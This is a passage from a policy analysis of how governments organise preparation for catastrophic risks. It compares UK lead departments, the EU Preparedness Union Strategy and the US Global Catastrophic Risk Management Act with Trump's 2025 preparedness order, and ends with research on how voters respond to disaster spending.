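One objection to central units is that they achieve little without budgets. They can call meetings and commission papers, but departments can still spend their money elsewhere. Hallett's account partly supports this, since she describes a system that concentrated on creating groups and documents instead of skills, technology and infrastructure. The Rough Sleepers Unit, which had money, is a more encouraging case. But these are two examples from one country, and a unit with no budget can still do well if the prime minister pays attention to it. Over twenty years, though, attention is a poor substitute for money, because laboratories and grain stores need funding every year.

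The centre can be given some financial power in two simple ways. One is a fund for measures that help against several risks, such as the emergency food programme that no single department would find worth its cost. The other is to let the central unit tell the finance ministry when a department has failed to make an agreed preparation, so that the ministry can withhold part of that department's budget until it does. The fund is better for new capabilities, while withholding money suits duties that departments already have but neglect, though it will make the central unit unpopular.

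Another objection to a whole-of-government approach is that a shared duty gives every department an excuse to leave the work to others. The government makes a version of this argument when it says that lead departments provide "a clear line of accountability". But lead departments have not solved this problem in Britain. Hallett quotes an official review from 2022, which found that in new kinds of crisis departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, while the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. In July 2025 a peer asked the government who would make sure that lead departments' plans were up to date, as Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* records. If nobody outside a department checks its plans, naming it as the lead does not make it accountable in practice.

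Assigning decisions works better than assigning whole risks. Making the agriculture ministry responsible for famine is clear but inadequate, because the ministry can't ration diesel. Requiring it to be able to start a national slaughter programme within 30 days gives one owner a specific task that an inspector can test. Decisions that involve a trade-off between departments should go to a named committee with a named chair.

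The most serious objection is that specialist departments know their risks best. The UK Government relies on it heavily, arguing that responsibility should sit with the body that has the best understanding, relationships and means of delivery. The objection is surely right about detail. Cabinet Office officials aren't virologists, and they would quickly become a bottleneck if they tried to run the preparations for every catastrophe themselves.

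But experts in a hazard aren't necessarily experts in its wider effects. Health officials know how a virus spreads, but they have no particular insight into what closing schools does to children or how long a treasury can pay people's wages. In 2020, preparation also fell short in the health department's own field, because its planning concentrated on influenza and the country had no system for testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly. Hallett thinks advisers had too little freedom to dissent and too little challenge from outside, which is a danger in any specialist group. There is therefore little case for letting departments judge their own readiness, even though there is a strong case for leaving the technical work with them.

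The harvest scenario shows how the work might be divided. The agriculture ministry would stay responsible for the crop forecasts and the slaughter plan, and the energy ministry would write rules in advance for closing biofuel plants. A central unit would prepare the five decisions that no ministry owns, with options for a shortage of one, three or five years, and a committee under the prime minister or deputy would make them. A statutory body would check each year whether the plans still worked and tell the legislature if they didn't. In an exercise, officials could give all six ministries the same forecast and time how long they took to agree on a ration. If they took six weeks, the imaginary country would lose about six weeks of food.

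## What does integration require beyond coordination?

In the harvest scenario, the agriculture ministry could send its crop forecasts to the other five ministries every morning and the country could still run out of grain. Somebody has to act on the forecasts, which may mean that a ministry fails at its own job. Integration, the last of the four principles, is meant to deal with this problem.

### Three ways of working together

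Cejudo and Michel (2015), in *Addressing fragmented government action*, separate three ideas that officials often treat as one:

- **Coordination** means that organizations share information and have clear rules about who does what. The energy ministry receives the crop forecasts and knows whom to call about them.
- **Coherence** means that policies support one another, or at least don't conflict. The energy ministry's biofuel rule lapses automatically when grain stocks fall below an agreed level.
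- **Integration** means that departments make their decisions according to a shared goal that overrides their own. If the goal is to feed everyone for three years, it determines the ration, the biofuel rule and the army's fuel allowance, even if the energy ministry then misses its targets.

Coordination doesn't guarantee coherence. Officials can meet every week and still leave two conflicting rules in place because nobody has analysed what the rules do. Coherent policies can also start to conflict if the ministries that run them don't talk to each other. Even in a government with perfect coordination and coherence, each ministry would still have its own budget and spend it on its own priorities.

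Cejudo and Michel's example is Mexico's National Crusade against Hunger, which covered 400 of the country's 2,457 municipalities. It linked 70 existing social programmes, later 90, from 19 ministries and agencies, with no new money. Ministers met at least twice a year to coordinate. They were also supposed to make the programmes coherent, so that one might supply a poor family's roof, another its walls and a third its floor. Integration would also require the walls programme, once it had finished its work in a region, to give part of its next budget to the roofs programme instead of expanding its own coverage.

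The Mexican government created some tools for such decisions, including a single register of beneficiaries and a control board that showed what each programme spent in each municipality. Cejudo and Michel describe the Crusade's design but don't report whether any ministry gave up money or whether hunger fell, so the case is a good illustration of integration but not evidence that it works. They also say that not every problem needs integration. A space agency can plan an asteroid deflection without sharing a goal with the health ministry.

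### Four dimensions of integration

*Toward a processual understanding of policy integration* (Candel and Biesbroek, 2016) treats integration as a matter of degree and judges it on four dimensions, each with four steps from low to high. The table simplifies and numbers the steps.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the government sees the problem | One department's business | One department's business, but others affect it | Several departments must coordinate | The whole government must deal with it |
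| Who is involved | One department | Others are concerned and occasionally exchange information | Two or more share formal responsibility and exchange information regularly | All relevant departments know their role, and those formally responsible work closely together |
| Goals | In one department's policies | In one or more other departments' policies | Coordinated across departments | Shared, under one overarching strategy |
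| Instruments, such as laws, funds and procedures | One department's own | Others adjust theirs to limit harm | Departments adapt theirs to tackle the problem jointly | A redesigned common set, with a body to steer and monitor it |

The dimensions often advance at different speeds. South Africa had an Integrated Food Security Strategy, but agricultural policy dominated the work, and the government largely neglected health, nutrition and inequality. Integration can also go backwards. Candel and Biesbroek note that Norway, Sweden and the European Union have discontinued efforts to build environmental aims into other policies.

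### Joining the risks together, and building them into policy

Integrating catastrophic risk can mean joining the risks together, through a common assessment, common reserves and a budget process that compares measures across hazards. It can also mean building catastrophic risk into ordinary decisions:

- A law on farming could come with an estimate of how much food the country would produce in a year of weak sunlight.
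- A budget could include the cost of replacing grain and medicines as they expire.
- Building standards could require every new hospital to run for a month without the electricity grid.
- A trade agreement could commit an exporter to keep selling a fixed share of its grain during a world shortage.

A government might produce an excellent joint assessment that no ministry uses. Or each ministry might write its own resilience rules without a common assessment, and they might all plan to rely on the same diesel supply.

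Cejudo and Michel would not call the four examples integration on their own. They argue that making one policy follow another, such as urban planning following environmental policy, only subordinates the first to the second. By their standard, ministers would have to decide together how much farm output or hospital spending to give up for protection against catastrophe. This standard is demanding, but under a looser one a government could claim success by adding a sentence about resilience to every law.

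### The European Union's Preparedness Union

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) is a good test because it attempts both kinds of integration. The Commission, the EU's executive, published it in March 2025, following a report by the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö. It names three shortcomings in how the EU handles crises:

1. The EU mostly reacts to crises and has no integrated assessment of risks and their knock-on effects.
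2. Its crisis tools are scattered across institutions and agencies, with weak links between civilian and military bodies.
3. Its structures lack scale and resources, its funding is inflexible, and businesses and the public are too little involved.

The strategy is based on all-hazards, whole-of-government and whole-of-society approaches, the last of which includes citizens, businesses and scientists. It also calls better preparedness "a matter of urgency", so it contains some version of all four principles.

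Three of its planned tools would address risks together. A comprehensive risk and threat assessment would combine national and EU assessments with intelligence, satellite data and information from businesses. A crisis dashboard would give decision-makers a single view of alert systems that now serve separate sectors. The stockpiling strategy would combine separate reserves of medical supplies, raw materials, energy equipment and shelter, and "potentially" food and water.

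"Preparedness by design" is the main tool for changing ordinary policy. Officials who draft a new law or programme are supposed to identify how the preferred option would affect preparedness and security. This could catch some mistakes, but officials may already have chosen the preferred option by the time they examine its effects, and the strategy doesn't require them to change an option that would do harm.

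The other commitments of this kind are also cautious. The Commission may address preparedness in its economic recommendations to member states. It will encourage states to consider whether new transport links should carry heavy military equipment, and it will use trade agreements to reduce dependence on a few suppliers. It will also assess the need for a Preparedness Law with common standards and measurable targets. Such a law would be much stronger than the other commitments.

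Much of the strategy is therefore about coordination. A planned crisis hub would support the services in charge of each sector "without taking over sectoral responsibilities". The European Commission's public summary, *Getting ready to respond to crises*, describes a whole-of-government approach as one in which departments "coordinate and collaborate". The reason for this limited role is partly legal, since the EU treaties give the Union only a supporting role in civil protection (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2025). Member states keep most of the power, so the hub couldn't order one of them to release its grain.

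### What the EU had delivered by late 2026

The European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication on the European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) lists 63 actions with indicative dates and marks 30 as key. Of the key actions, 13 were due in 2025, 12 in 2026 and 5 in 2027. By late 2026, at least six had led to the main proposal, strategy or guidelines promised. The table shows those six and the three others that matter most for integration.

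| Key action | Due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 2025 | Strategy published in June 2025 |
| Stockpiling strategy | 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Revised Civil Protection Mechanism | 2025 | Law proposed in July 2025 |
| Preparedness in schools | 2025 | Guidelines issued in November 2026 |
| 72-hour self-sufficiency | 2026 | Guidelines issued in November 2026 |
| Public awareness of risks | 2026 | Guidelines issued and annual Preparedness Day proposed |
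| Crisis dashboard | 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Joint risk and threat assessment | 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Crisis coordination hub | 2027 | Not yet due |

EUbusiness' *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis* (2026) reports that the EU's November guidelines are not binding. They cover emergency supplies for the home, lessons for young children, the needs of disabled people and how authorities should communicate risks. The first Preparedness Day would be on 23 October 2027.

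The Commission has also made progress outside the 30 key actions. In November 2026 it published five roadmaps for vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities* (2026). Each uses one threat as a prototype for a wider group. For example, pandemic influenza represents respiratory threats, and Ebola and its relatives represent those that spread by direct contact. The roadmaps also identify shortages and where manufacturers should invest, which makes them more useful than a general call for readiness.

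All six outputs in the table are documents. In most cases the Commission had promised a document, but having a stockpiling strategy is not the same as having stockpiles. *Not just an addendum* (EUISS, July 2026), a brief from the EU's own security research institute, finds no continent-wide approach that sets objectives, identifies resources and gives each country targets. The causes it lists include the lack of common spending guidelines, different views of the threat and governments' concerns about their national powers. It also finds that information-sharing is limited, so even the coordination is incomplete.

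Funding is another weak point. The European Commission describes current crisis funding as a patchwork of programmes, most of them not designed for crises. The EESC (2025), which represents employers, workers and civil society, backed the strategy in September 2025 but warned that it needed funding. Preparedness also competes for attention. According to *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (EPRS, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission has announced more than 400 initiatives since December 2024. Almost half concern prosperity and competitiveness, and one in seven concerns defence and security.

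### Does the strategy reach global catastrophes?

The strategy's stated goal is broad enough to include them, since it is to manage threats of any nature or origin and to preserve the vital functions of society "in all circumstances". The European Union's factsheet *EU Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) lists a narrower set of key risks: natural disasters such as floods and earthquakes, industrial accidents, technological failures, pandemics, cyberattacks, sabotage and armed conflict.

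Pandemics and climate change are therefore covered, at least in part. The full strategy doesn't mention AI, asteroids, volcanic eruptions or nuclear war. It refers to nuclear threats only alongside chemical, biological and radiological ones, in passages on medical supplies and the EU's reserve of emergency equipment. The European Commission's later *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) does mention AI, listing rogue AI agents that hack other systems alongside Russian attacks and wildfires.

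The larger problem is that several of the strategy's measures, like ordinary disaster plans, depend on outside help, and adding more hazards to the list wouldn't solve it. Households need supplies for 72 hours because the authorities should reach them after that. Under the Civil Protection Mechanism, countries with spare firefighting aircraft or medical teams send them to countries in trouble. New trade agreements reduce the danger that one supplier will stop selling. In a nuclear winter, all 27 member states would be short of food at once, and their new suppliers would probably ban exports.

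In a September 2026 study, the Commission's scientists began to examine how climate hazards, security threats and structural weaknesses could together overwhelm the present system by 2040 (reported in The Brussels Times, *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems*, 2026). The study recommends 12 priority capabilities, including early warning and the continuity of essential services. But apart from pandemics, the strategy mostly covers crises no larger than regional ones. The Commission could extend it at little cost by adding a scenario to the joint assessment in which every member state and its main trading partners lose a harvest. This would make it hard to keep listing food as only a "potential" part of the stockpile.

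### Scoring the strategy

Candel and Biesbroek's steps give the following rough scores for how far the EU has integrated its preparation for crises in general.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the EU sees the problem | 4 | The strategy treats preparedness as a task for all sectors and levels of government |
| Who is involved | 3 | Many services have formal roles, but they share too little information |
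| Goals | 3 | There is one overarching strategy, but no common targets for each country |
| Instruments | 2 | Sector rules and funds remain largely separate, and most new tools are guidance |

These scores are judgements, and a reader who gave more weight to the published strategy might raise the score for goals to 4. If the EU completed all 30 key actions, the score for instruments would probably reach 3. A score of 4 would require a body that could steer the work of different sectors, which the hub's mandate rules out.

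The EU would score 1 on every dimension for global catastrophes as a group, because the framework counts only policies that deliberately address a problem and the strategy doesn't identify this group as one. The low score is partly a limitation of the framework, since grain bought for a war would feed people just as well after an eruption. But reserves bought for another purpose may be far too small.

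The gap between ideas and instruments fits a separate case study of EU policy, in which Candel and Biesbroek found more integrated goals and instruments in preparatory documents than in the laws that passed. The preparedness strategy is itself a preparatory document, so its score for goals may fall once national governments have negotiated the details.

### Why integrated strategies often stay symbolic

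The EU's difficulty is common. Candel (2019), in *The expediency of policy integration*, reports that many attempts at integration remain symbolic. Governments either announce shared goals without the money or rules to reach them, or adopt the rules but don't fully carry them out. Examples include sustainable development strategies, climate plans, food security strategies and efforts to make farm policy greener.

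Candel identifies two conditions for better integration. One is capacity, which includes the skill to analyse problems that cross departmental lines, the staff and money to act, and enough political support to continue. The other is leadership, which is missing more often. Governments have invested in staff and procedures for sustainable development, but these proved ineffective when environmental goals clashed with economic ones. Even when there is a leader, they may prefer the economic goal or lack the power to overcome resistance.

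Catastrophic risk is likely to be a harder case. A minister who cleans up a polluted river can take credit before the next election because voters can see the result, but one who gives up part of a budget for a food reserve may never see it used.

The evidence that integration works is also thin. Candel cites Brazil's Zero Hunger programme and American pollution control in the 1970s as apparent successes, but calls the evidence anecdotal. The evidence of failure also comes mostly from case studies, so nobody knows what share of integrated strategies succeed. It's fair to conclude that publishing a strategy is weak evidence of change, but not that integration is bound to fail.

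### Lost expertise and extra paperwork

Even real integration has drawbacks. It takes staff and money from other work, and uniting departments around one problem can divide them on another. For instance, putting energy and climate policy in a single department may create a new silo. Some overlap between departments is also useful, because one may notice a danger that another misses.

Suppose two disease-monitoring units each miss 20% of new outbreaks, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 4%. If a government merged them to save money and the new unit was as good as either old one, it would miss 20%, five times as many. Real units often share data and assumptions, so the loss would usually be smaller, but the risk of such a loss is a reason for caution about closing a unit merely because it duplicates another.

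This is a strong argument against merging specialist bodies, but a weaker one against shared goals. According to earlier research cited by Candel, central procedures should coordinate departments' programmes, not replace them. Virologists and volcanologists can keep their own laboratories while ministers decide how to divide the money between them. But if catastrophic risk became a minor duty of every official, perhaps nobody would know enough to notice a bad plan.

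Preparedness by design runs this risk. If each check took one official two weeks, checking 400 initiatives would take about 17 years of one person's work, which the Commission has enough staff to do. It would be worse if officials came to write the same reassuring paragraph every time. They will be under pressure to keep the checks short, because the Commission is also trying to simplify its rules and says its proposals could save €22.3 billion a year in administrative costs.

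A simple way to judge the checks would be to publish how many proposals they changed. If officials examined 400 and altered none, the checks would be a formality. The Commission might do better to examine only the proposals that matter most for survival in a crisis, such as those on food, energy, medicines and transport, and to compare every serious option before choosing one. It could start with the EU's plan for more organic farming, since the plan's effect on the food supply would depend on which catastrophe occurred.

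## What happened when the United States put the approach into law?

The United States began with a law, whereas the European Union has a preparedness strategy and may later add a law. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence act. Just over two years later, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from the all-hazards approach, on which part of the Act depends. The Act remains in force, so agencies have to follow both the Act and the order.

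### What the Act requires

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess global catastrophic risk together with senior officials from across the government. The group extends well beyond the agencies that deal with particular hazards and includes the Treasury, the FBI, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's national security adviser.

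The assessment must include expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, separate analyses of the most worrying threats, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. It must also list threats comprehensively, including very unlikely ones, and explain them in terms lay readers can follow.

Federal agencies coordinate their work through Federal Interagency Operational Plans. One of these, FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, guides agencies after any incident that needs several of them to respond. The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex to every plan, with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophic incident. The strategy must cover basic needs, public alerts when danger is rising, domestic supplies of essential goods, and relief agreements with allies. It must also encourage people and communities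 to make their own preparations.

The U.S. Code requires the planners to make some grim assumptions:

- Several levels of critical infrastructure have failed.
- State, local and tribal governments are just as badly hit, or can barely function.
- The emergency exceeds what those governments can handle under the usual disaster laws.
- The armed forces are busy fighting, or for some other reason can't help much.

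This is almost purely all-hazards planning, and it mostly avoids relying on outside help. The exception is the agreements with allies, who would have little to spare if the same catastrophe had hit them.

FEMA must then lead a national exercise to test the strategy, and the Secretary must send Congress recommendations and a report on the results. But the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, and it provides no money. If the exercise showed that the country had stored too little food, the Secretary could report the shortage to Congress but could not use the Act to fix it.

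### What Congress removed

The bill that the U.S. Senate received in June 2022 was stronger than the enacted law. It would have required the president to set up a standing committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, co-chaired by a senior representative of the president and a FEMA deputy administrator. The president would also have had to send Congress the assessment and then, within 180 days, a second report, with a proposed budget, on whether the government's plans to keep operating would work in a global catastrophe. The law requires neither the committee nor the second report.

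The most damaging change, though it looks minor, was the removal of the deadline for the strategy for protecting civilians. The June bill gave the president a year to produce the strategy, but the enacted law put it in the annex and set no date for it. The exercise is due within a year of the annex, and the report within a year of the exercise, so an administration can avoid both deadlines by never writing the annex. If the Secretary added the annex on 1 January 2027, FEMA would have until January 2028 to hold the exercise, and the report might not reach Congress until January 2029, more than six years after the Act passed.

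### What agencies delivered

| Duty | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | Published in October 2024 |
| Catastrophic incident annex | None | No public version |
| Exercise to test the strategy | One year after the annex | No public record |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | No public record |
| Report on the strategy and exercise | One year after the exercise | No public record |

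The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND to carry out the assessment (RAND, 2024). RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

The study also differs from what Congress ordered. The law requires a comprehensive list of threats, but the study focuses on the six that the law gives as examples. The law lets the Secretary leave out numbers for individual threats where they wouldn't be credible, but makes no such exception for the combined 30-year estimate, which is even harder to defend. Willis and colleagues had good reasons for not centring their work on probabilities, so Congress probably asked for too much on this point.

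As far as the public record shows, the United States has studied catastrophes as the Act requires but has not carried out the preparations it requires. An annex may exist in an unpublished plan, but a completed process would probably have left some public trace, because an exercise would involve many agencies and the report has to go to Congress.

### The 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, on 18 March 2025. Its premise is that states, local governments and individuals manage preparedness best, with the federal government in support. It required the national security adviser to publish a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and to review the main federal policies on infrastructure, continuity of government and emergency response within 180 to 240 days.

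The review had to recommend a shift from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one for infrastructure, and a move away from an all-hazards approach for preparedness and response. The order does not define "all-hazards" or "risk-informed". The policies under review included a memorandum on protecting food and agriculture and the 2011 directive that built federal planning around capabilities.

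The order also called for a National Risk Register within 240 days to quantify "natural and malign" risks to the country's infrastructure, related systems and their users. These numbers are supposed to inform federal budget priorities, intelligence work, and investment by states and companies. Officials must revise the register at least every four years.

Federal planners use six overlapping sets of functions, including the National Essential Functions, National Critical Functions and Emergency Support Functions. Another provision of the order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes to them. Having fewer sets would not require planners to abandon planning by function.

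The strategy was due on 16 June 2025. The White House released it a year late, on 24 June 2026 (IANS, *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats*, 2026).

### The administration's case

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) claims that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". Its first reason is the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers. GAO's *Disaster Risk*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, also finds that natural disasters have become more frequent and more expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* describes growth in the number, size and complexity of the incidents FEMA supports, partly because Congress keeps giving the agency more to do.

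The second reason the White House gives is that many states rely on federal grants to deal with disruptions they could have predicted, which makes the federal government the country's default insurer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood wall costs $40 million and would prevent $100 million of damage. The wall is worth building. But if the federal government pays for three-quarters of the damage after a flood, the wall saves the state only $25 million, so the state is better off not building it.

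The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) reports that some scholars, insurers and nonprofits share the Trump administration's worry that federal relief weakens the incentive to prepare. It adds that GAO has repeatedly found that FEMA may overestimate the need for federal help.

The White House also complains that current policy lacks priorities. It calls the all-hazards approach one-size-fits-all and says it was designed for isolated emergencies instead of disruption across whole systems. It wants officials to rank risks, choose investments with a measurable return, and base their numbers on realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

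This argument has some merit, because a budget office can't use an all-hazards plan to decide whether to spend more on shelters or on vaccines. The register would at least include an attempt at that comparison and connect it to the budget, which the 2022 Act never did.

### The reply

Emergency managers have mostly objected to losing federal support. According to the Congressional Research Service, many emergency managers and state and local governments resisted earlier FEMA proposals to reduce or end its role in smaller incidents, which FEMA eventually withdrew or suspended. Some observers want FEMA to do more, especially for rural and low-income communities. A poor county may not be able to afford a flood wall even when it has good reason to build one.

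An advocate of all-hazards planning would reply that it has little to do with the first two complaints. Costs can rise because more storms hit more expensive buildings, however officials write their plans. The flood-wall problem comes from the rules on who pays for damage. Congress could make the states pay for every flood while each state kept an all-hazards plan, or it could keep paying while federal planners prepared for only three hazards.

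The 2022 Act already addresses the complaint that federal planning suits only isolated emergencies, because the annex must assume that transport, communications, energy, health care and water may all fail together. If the problem persists, finishing the annex would be an obvious remedy.

Relying on the states also works much better for ordinary disasters than for global ones. Under the strategy, states should help one another before they turn to Washington. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 2% chance a year of losing one vital transformer, independently of the others. Four shared spares would be enough in about 997 years out of 1,000, so the states would not need to buy one each. But a severe solar storm could destroy transformers in 30 states on the same night, and four spares would then help at most four of them. Reviewing each state's plan separately might not reveal this problem, because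 many states could be relying on the same spares.

National oversight of this kind may be getting weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, published in March 2026, reports that in 2025 the administration eliminated the legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure companies, and that it proposed budgets that would shrink their partnerships. A replacement for the framework was under consideration in early 2026. If Congress moved the main responsibilities to the states, a variety of local systems would probably replace the national one. Local officials may well know their own bridges and power stations better, but a national grid failure would cross state boundaries.

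### Do the two approaches conflict?

They needn't. An agency could rank its risks first and then build whatever the top ten have in common.

The policy that Trump's order put under review already tried both to cover all hazards and to set priorities by risk. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) promised to protect infrastructure against "all threats and hazards", and the memorandum, issued the same day, made a "risk-based approach" one of its principles. In *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats*, Easterly, who then led the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote that officials and their partners would identify and reduce the risks within each sector, across sectors and to the whole nation. Setting priorities by risk was therefore not new in 2025, but the order dropped the commitment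 to cover all hazards.

The 2026 strategy also keeps more of the old thinking than its language suggests. The White House calls for an "integrative, unified resilience approach" and wants the federal government to concentrate on events that no state can manage alone, which include every global catastrophe. The administration still uses the phrase "whole-of-government", most recently in a late-November White House release, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Of the four principles, it has rejected only the all-hazards approach by name.

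| Question | 2022 Act | 2025 order and 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | All global catastrophic threats, even very unlikely ones | Realistic ones; the register covers natural and malign risks to infrastructure |
| What can states do? | Perhaps very little | Manage most incidents themselves |
| What is the federal role? | Meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe | Handle events no state can manage |
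| What should individuals do? | Prepare, and not rely on government relief | Prepare, as the "first line of resilience" |
| How often do officials review the risks? | Every ten years | At least every four years |
| Do the results affect budgets? | Only through advice to Congress | The register informs federal priorities |

The rows on states and the federal role don't contradict each other, because they describe different events. A state can be responsible for handling its own floods and still be helpless in a nuclear winter. If states took over more routine disasters, FEMA might have more time for catastrophes, but someone would have to assign it that work. The strategy has no budget or deadlines and doesn't name a lead agency.

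The newer policy is better on the last two rows of the table. It reviews the risks every four years rather than every ten, and its risk assessment feeds into the budget rather than ending in a report.

The main conflict is over which risks count. Congress asked for even very unlikely risks to be included, while the White House wants realistic scenarios and doesn't explain what makes a scenario realistic. If "realistic" means there is good evidence that such an event can happen, supereruptions and severe pandemics easily qualify. If it means the event is likely to happen soon, supereruptions and most of the other dangers Congress named don't qualify. An AI catastrophe might not qualify under either definition.

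The strategy's examples suggest a narrow reading. It mentions cyberattacks, wildfires and space weather, but not pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes or climate change, and it treats AI as a technology to build and use. The register's scope may also exclude laboratory accidents and unintended harm from AI systems, since these are neither natural nor malign. A catastrophe that ruined harvests but left roads and power stations intact might also fall outside a register of risks to infrastructure, depending on how officials interpret "related systems".

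The administration could remove most of this conflict by defining a realistic scenario as any scenario, however rare, that sound evidence supports, and by writing the annex as its plan for the events that no state can manage. It would then be complying with the 2022 Act while carrying out its own strategy.

### The register and the reform bills in late 2026

The National Risk Register was due on 13 November 2025. In June 2026 the White House still described it as something to be implemented, and the government had published no register by early December. The order told officials to develop the register but did not require them to publish it, so an internal version may exist. But one purpose of the register is to guide investment by states and companies, which a secret version can hardly do. FEMA's National Risk Index, the subject of GAO's September report, is a separate tool that communities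 use to look up their disaster risk.

The main reform bill is the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, or FEMA Act. It would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security, make it an independent agency with cabinet-level status, and remove terrorism from its stated mission. Much of the rest concerns grants. The bill would speed up rebuilding money, give disaster survivors a single application form, and distribute some prevention funds by formula. Emergency managers' associations, cities and counties support it. None of these provisions targets global catastrophe, although a FEMA administrator with direct access to the president might find it easier to settle disputes between departments.

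A House committee approved the bill by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that by the end of June 2026 the bill had 87 co-sponsors from both parties but no companion bill in the Senate. In July its sponsors tried again to build support. Newhouse (2026) reports in *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* that witnesses testified the bill would make aid easier to obtain. The next day, Davidson (2026) noted in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* that the full House had still not voted on it.

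This bill has little time left, because bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Republicans lost both chambers in November, and Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that House leaders had to cancel a planned vote because so many members were missing. The bill has a reasonable chance of returning, since the committee's senior Democrat, Rick Larsen, is one of its sponsors.

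The administration has its own plans for FEMA. In May 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, repeated Trump's call to eliminate the agency "as it exists today". A review council Trump had created was due to report that October but didn't until May 2026. It disagreed with the bill about FEMA's relationship to the department. It wanted to phase in its changes over two to three years, and many of them probably need legislation. Cameron Hamilton became the agency's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term in August, and Frank (2026) judged in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* that his arrival made an overhaul likely.

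No single official is responsible for all of this. Bills in earlier Congresses proposed a Chief Resilience Officer in the White House, mainly to coordinate adaptation to climate change, but they did not become law, and the 2026 strategy doesn't create the post. Trump's order makes the national security adviser responsible for the strategy and the register, while the 2022 Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the assessment and the annex. If FEMA left the department and Congress didn't transfer those duties too, the Secretary would have to write the annex for plans that another agency ran.

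## Why do institutions resist a cross-domain approach?

Institutions resist a cross-domain approach, which governs several kinds of catastrophe together, because it requires voters, officials, legislators and whole countries to accept burdens now for benefits that arrive later or go mostly to someone else. One administration's priorities might explain why so much of the 2022 Act has not been implemented, but they don't explain why Britain's lead departments couldn't settle disputes with other ministries, or why many integrated strategies have stayed symbolic under governments that supported them.

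### Do voters punish preparation?

Politicians who think voters ignore disaster preparation have some evidence for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and tested whether the president's party did better in a county after each kind of spending rose there. They controlled for each county's lasting characteristics, national conditions in each election, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. Controlling for the previous vote matters because administrations sent more relief to friendly counties, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of earlier support.

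Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, and nationally each extra vote cost about $27,000. The federal government also spent far more on relief than on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, averaging $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

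Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The second figure assumes a 4% interest rate and that the protection loses 6% of its value each year. Both estimates are imprecise, and the statistical margin of error alone puts the total anywhere from about $3 to $27. They are also averages for past projects, so the next dollar would prevent less if agencies had already chosen the best projects.

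Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they were large, or when they started and finished within one presidential term and the incumbent could easily claim credit. Even relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, while collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, had no effect. Since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to them directly.

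*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found strong public support for preparing for disasters, based on surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. When respondents rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election, higher spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as higher spending on relief. Respondents had been told that the governor raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for the higher spending.

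The survey's wording may have raised support for prevention. It defined prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which encourages people to imagine a project that works. A real flood wall may run over budget and then not be needed for decades. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention held at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to about one referendum, but it still counts against the idea that voters dislike paying for prevention.

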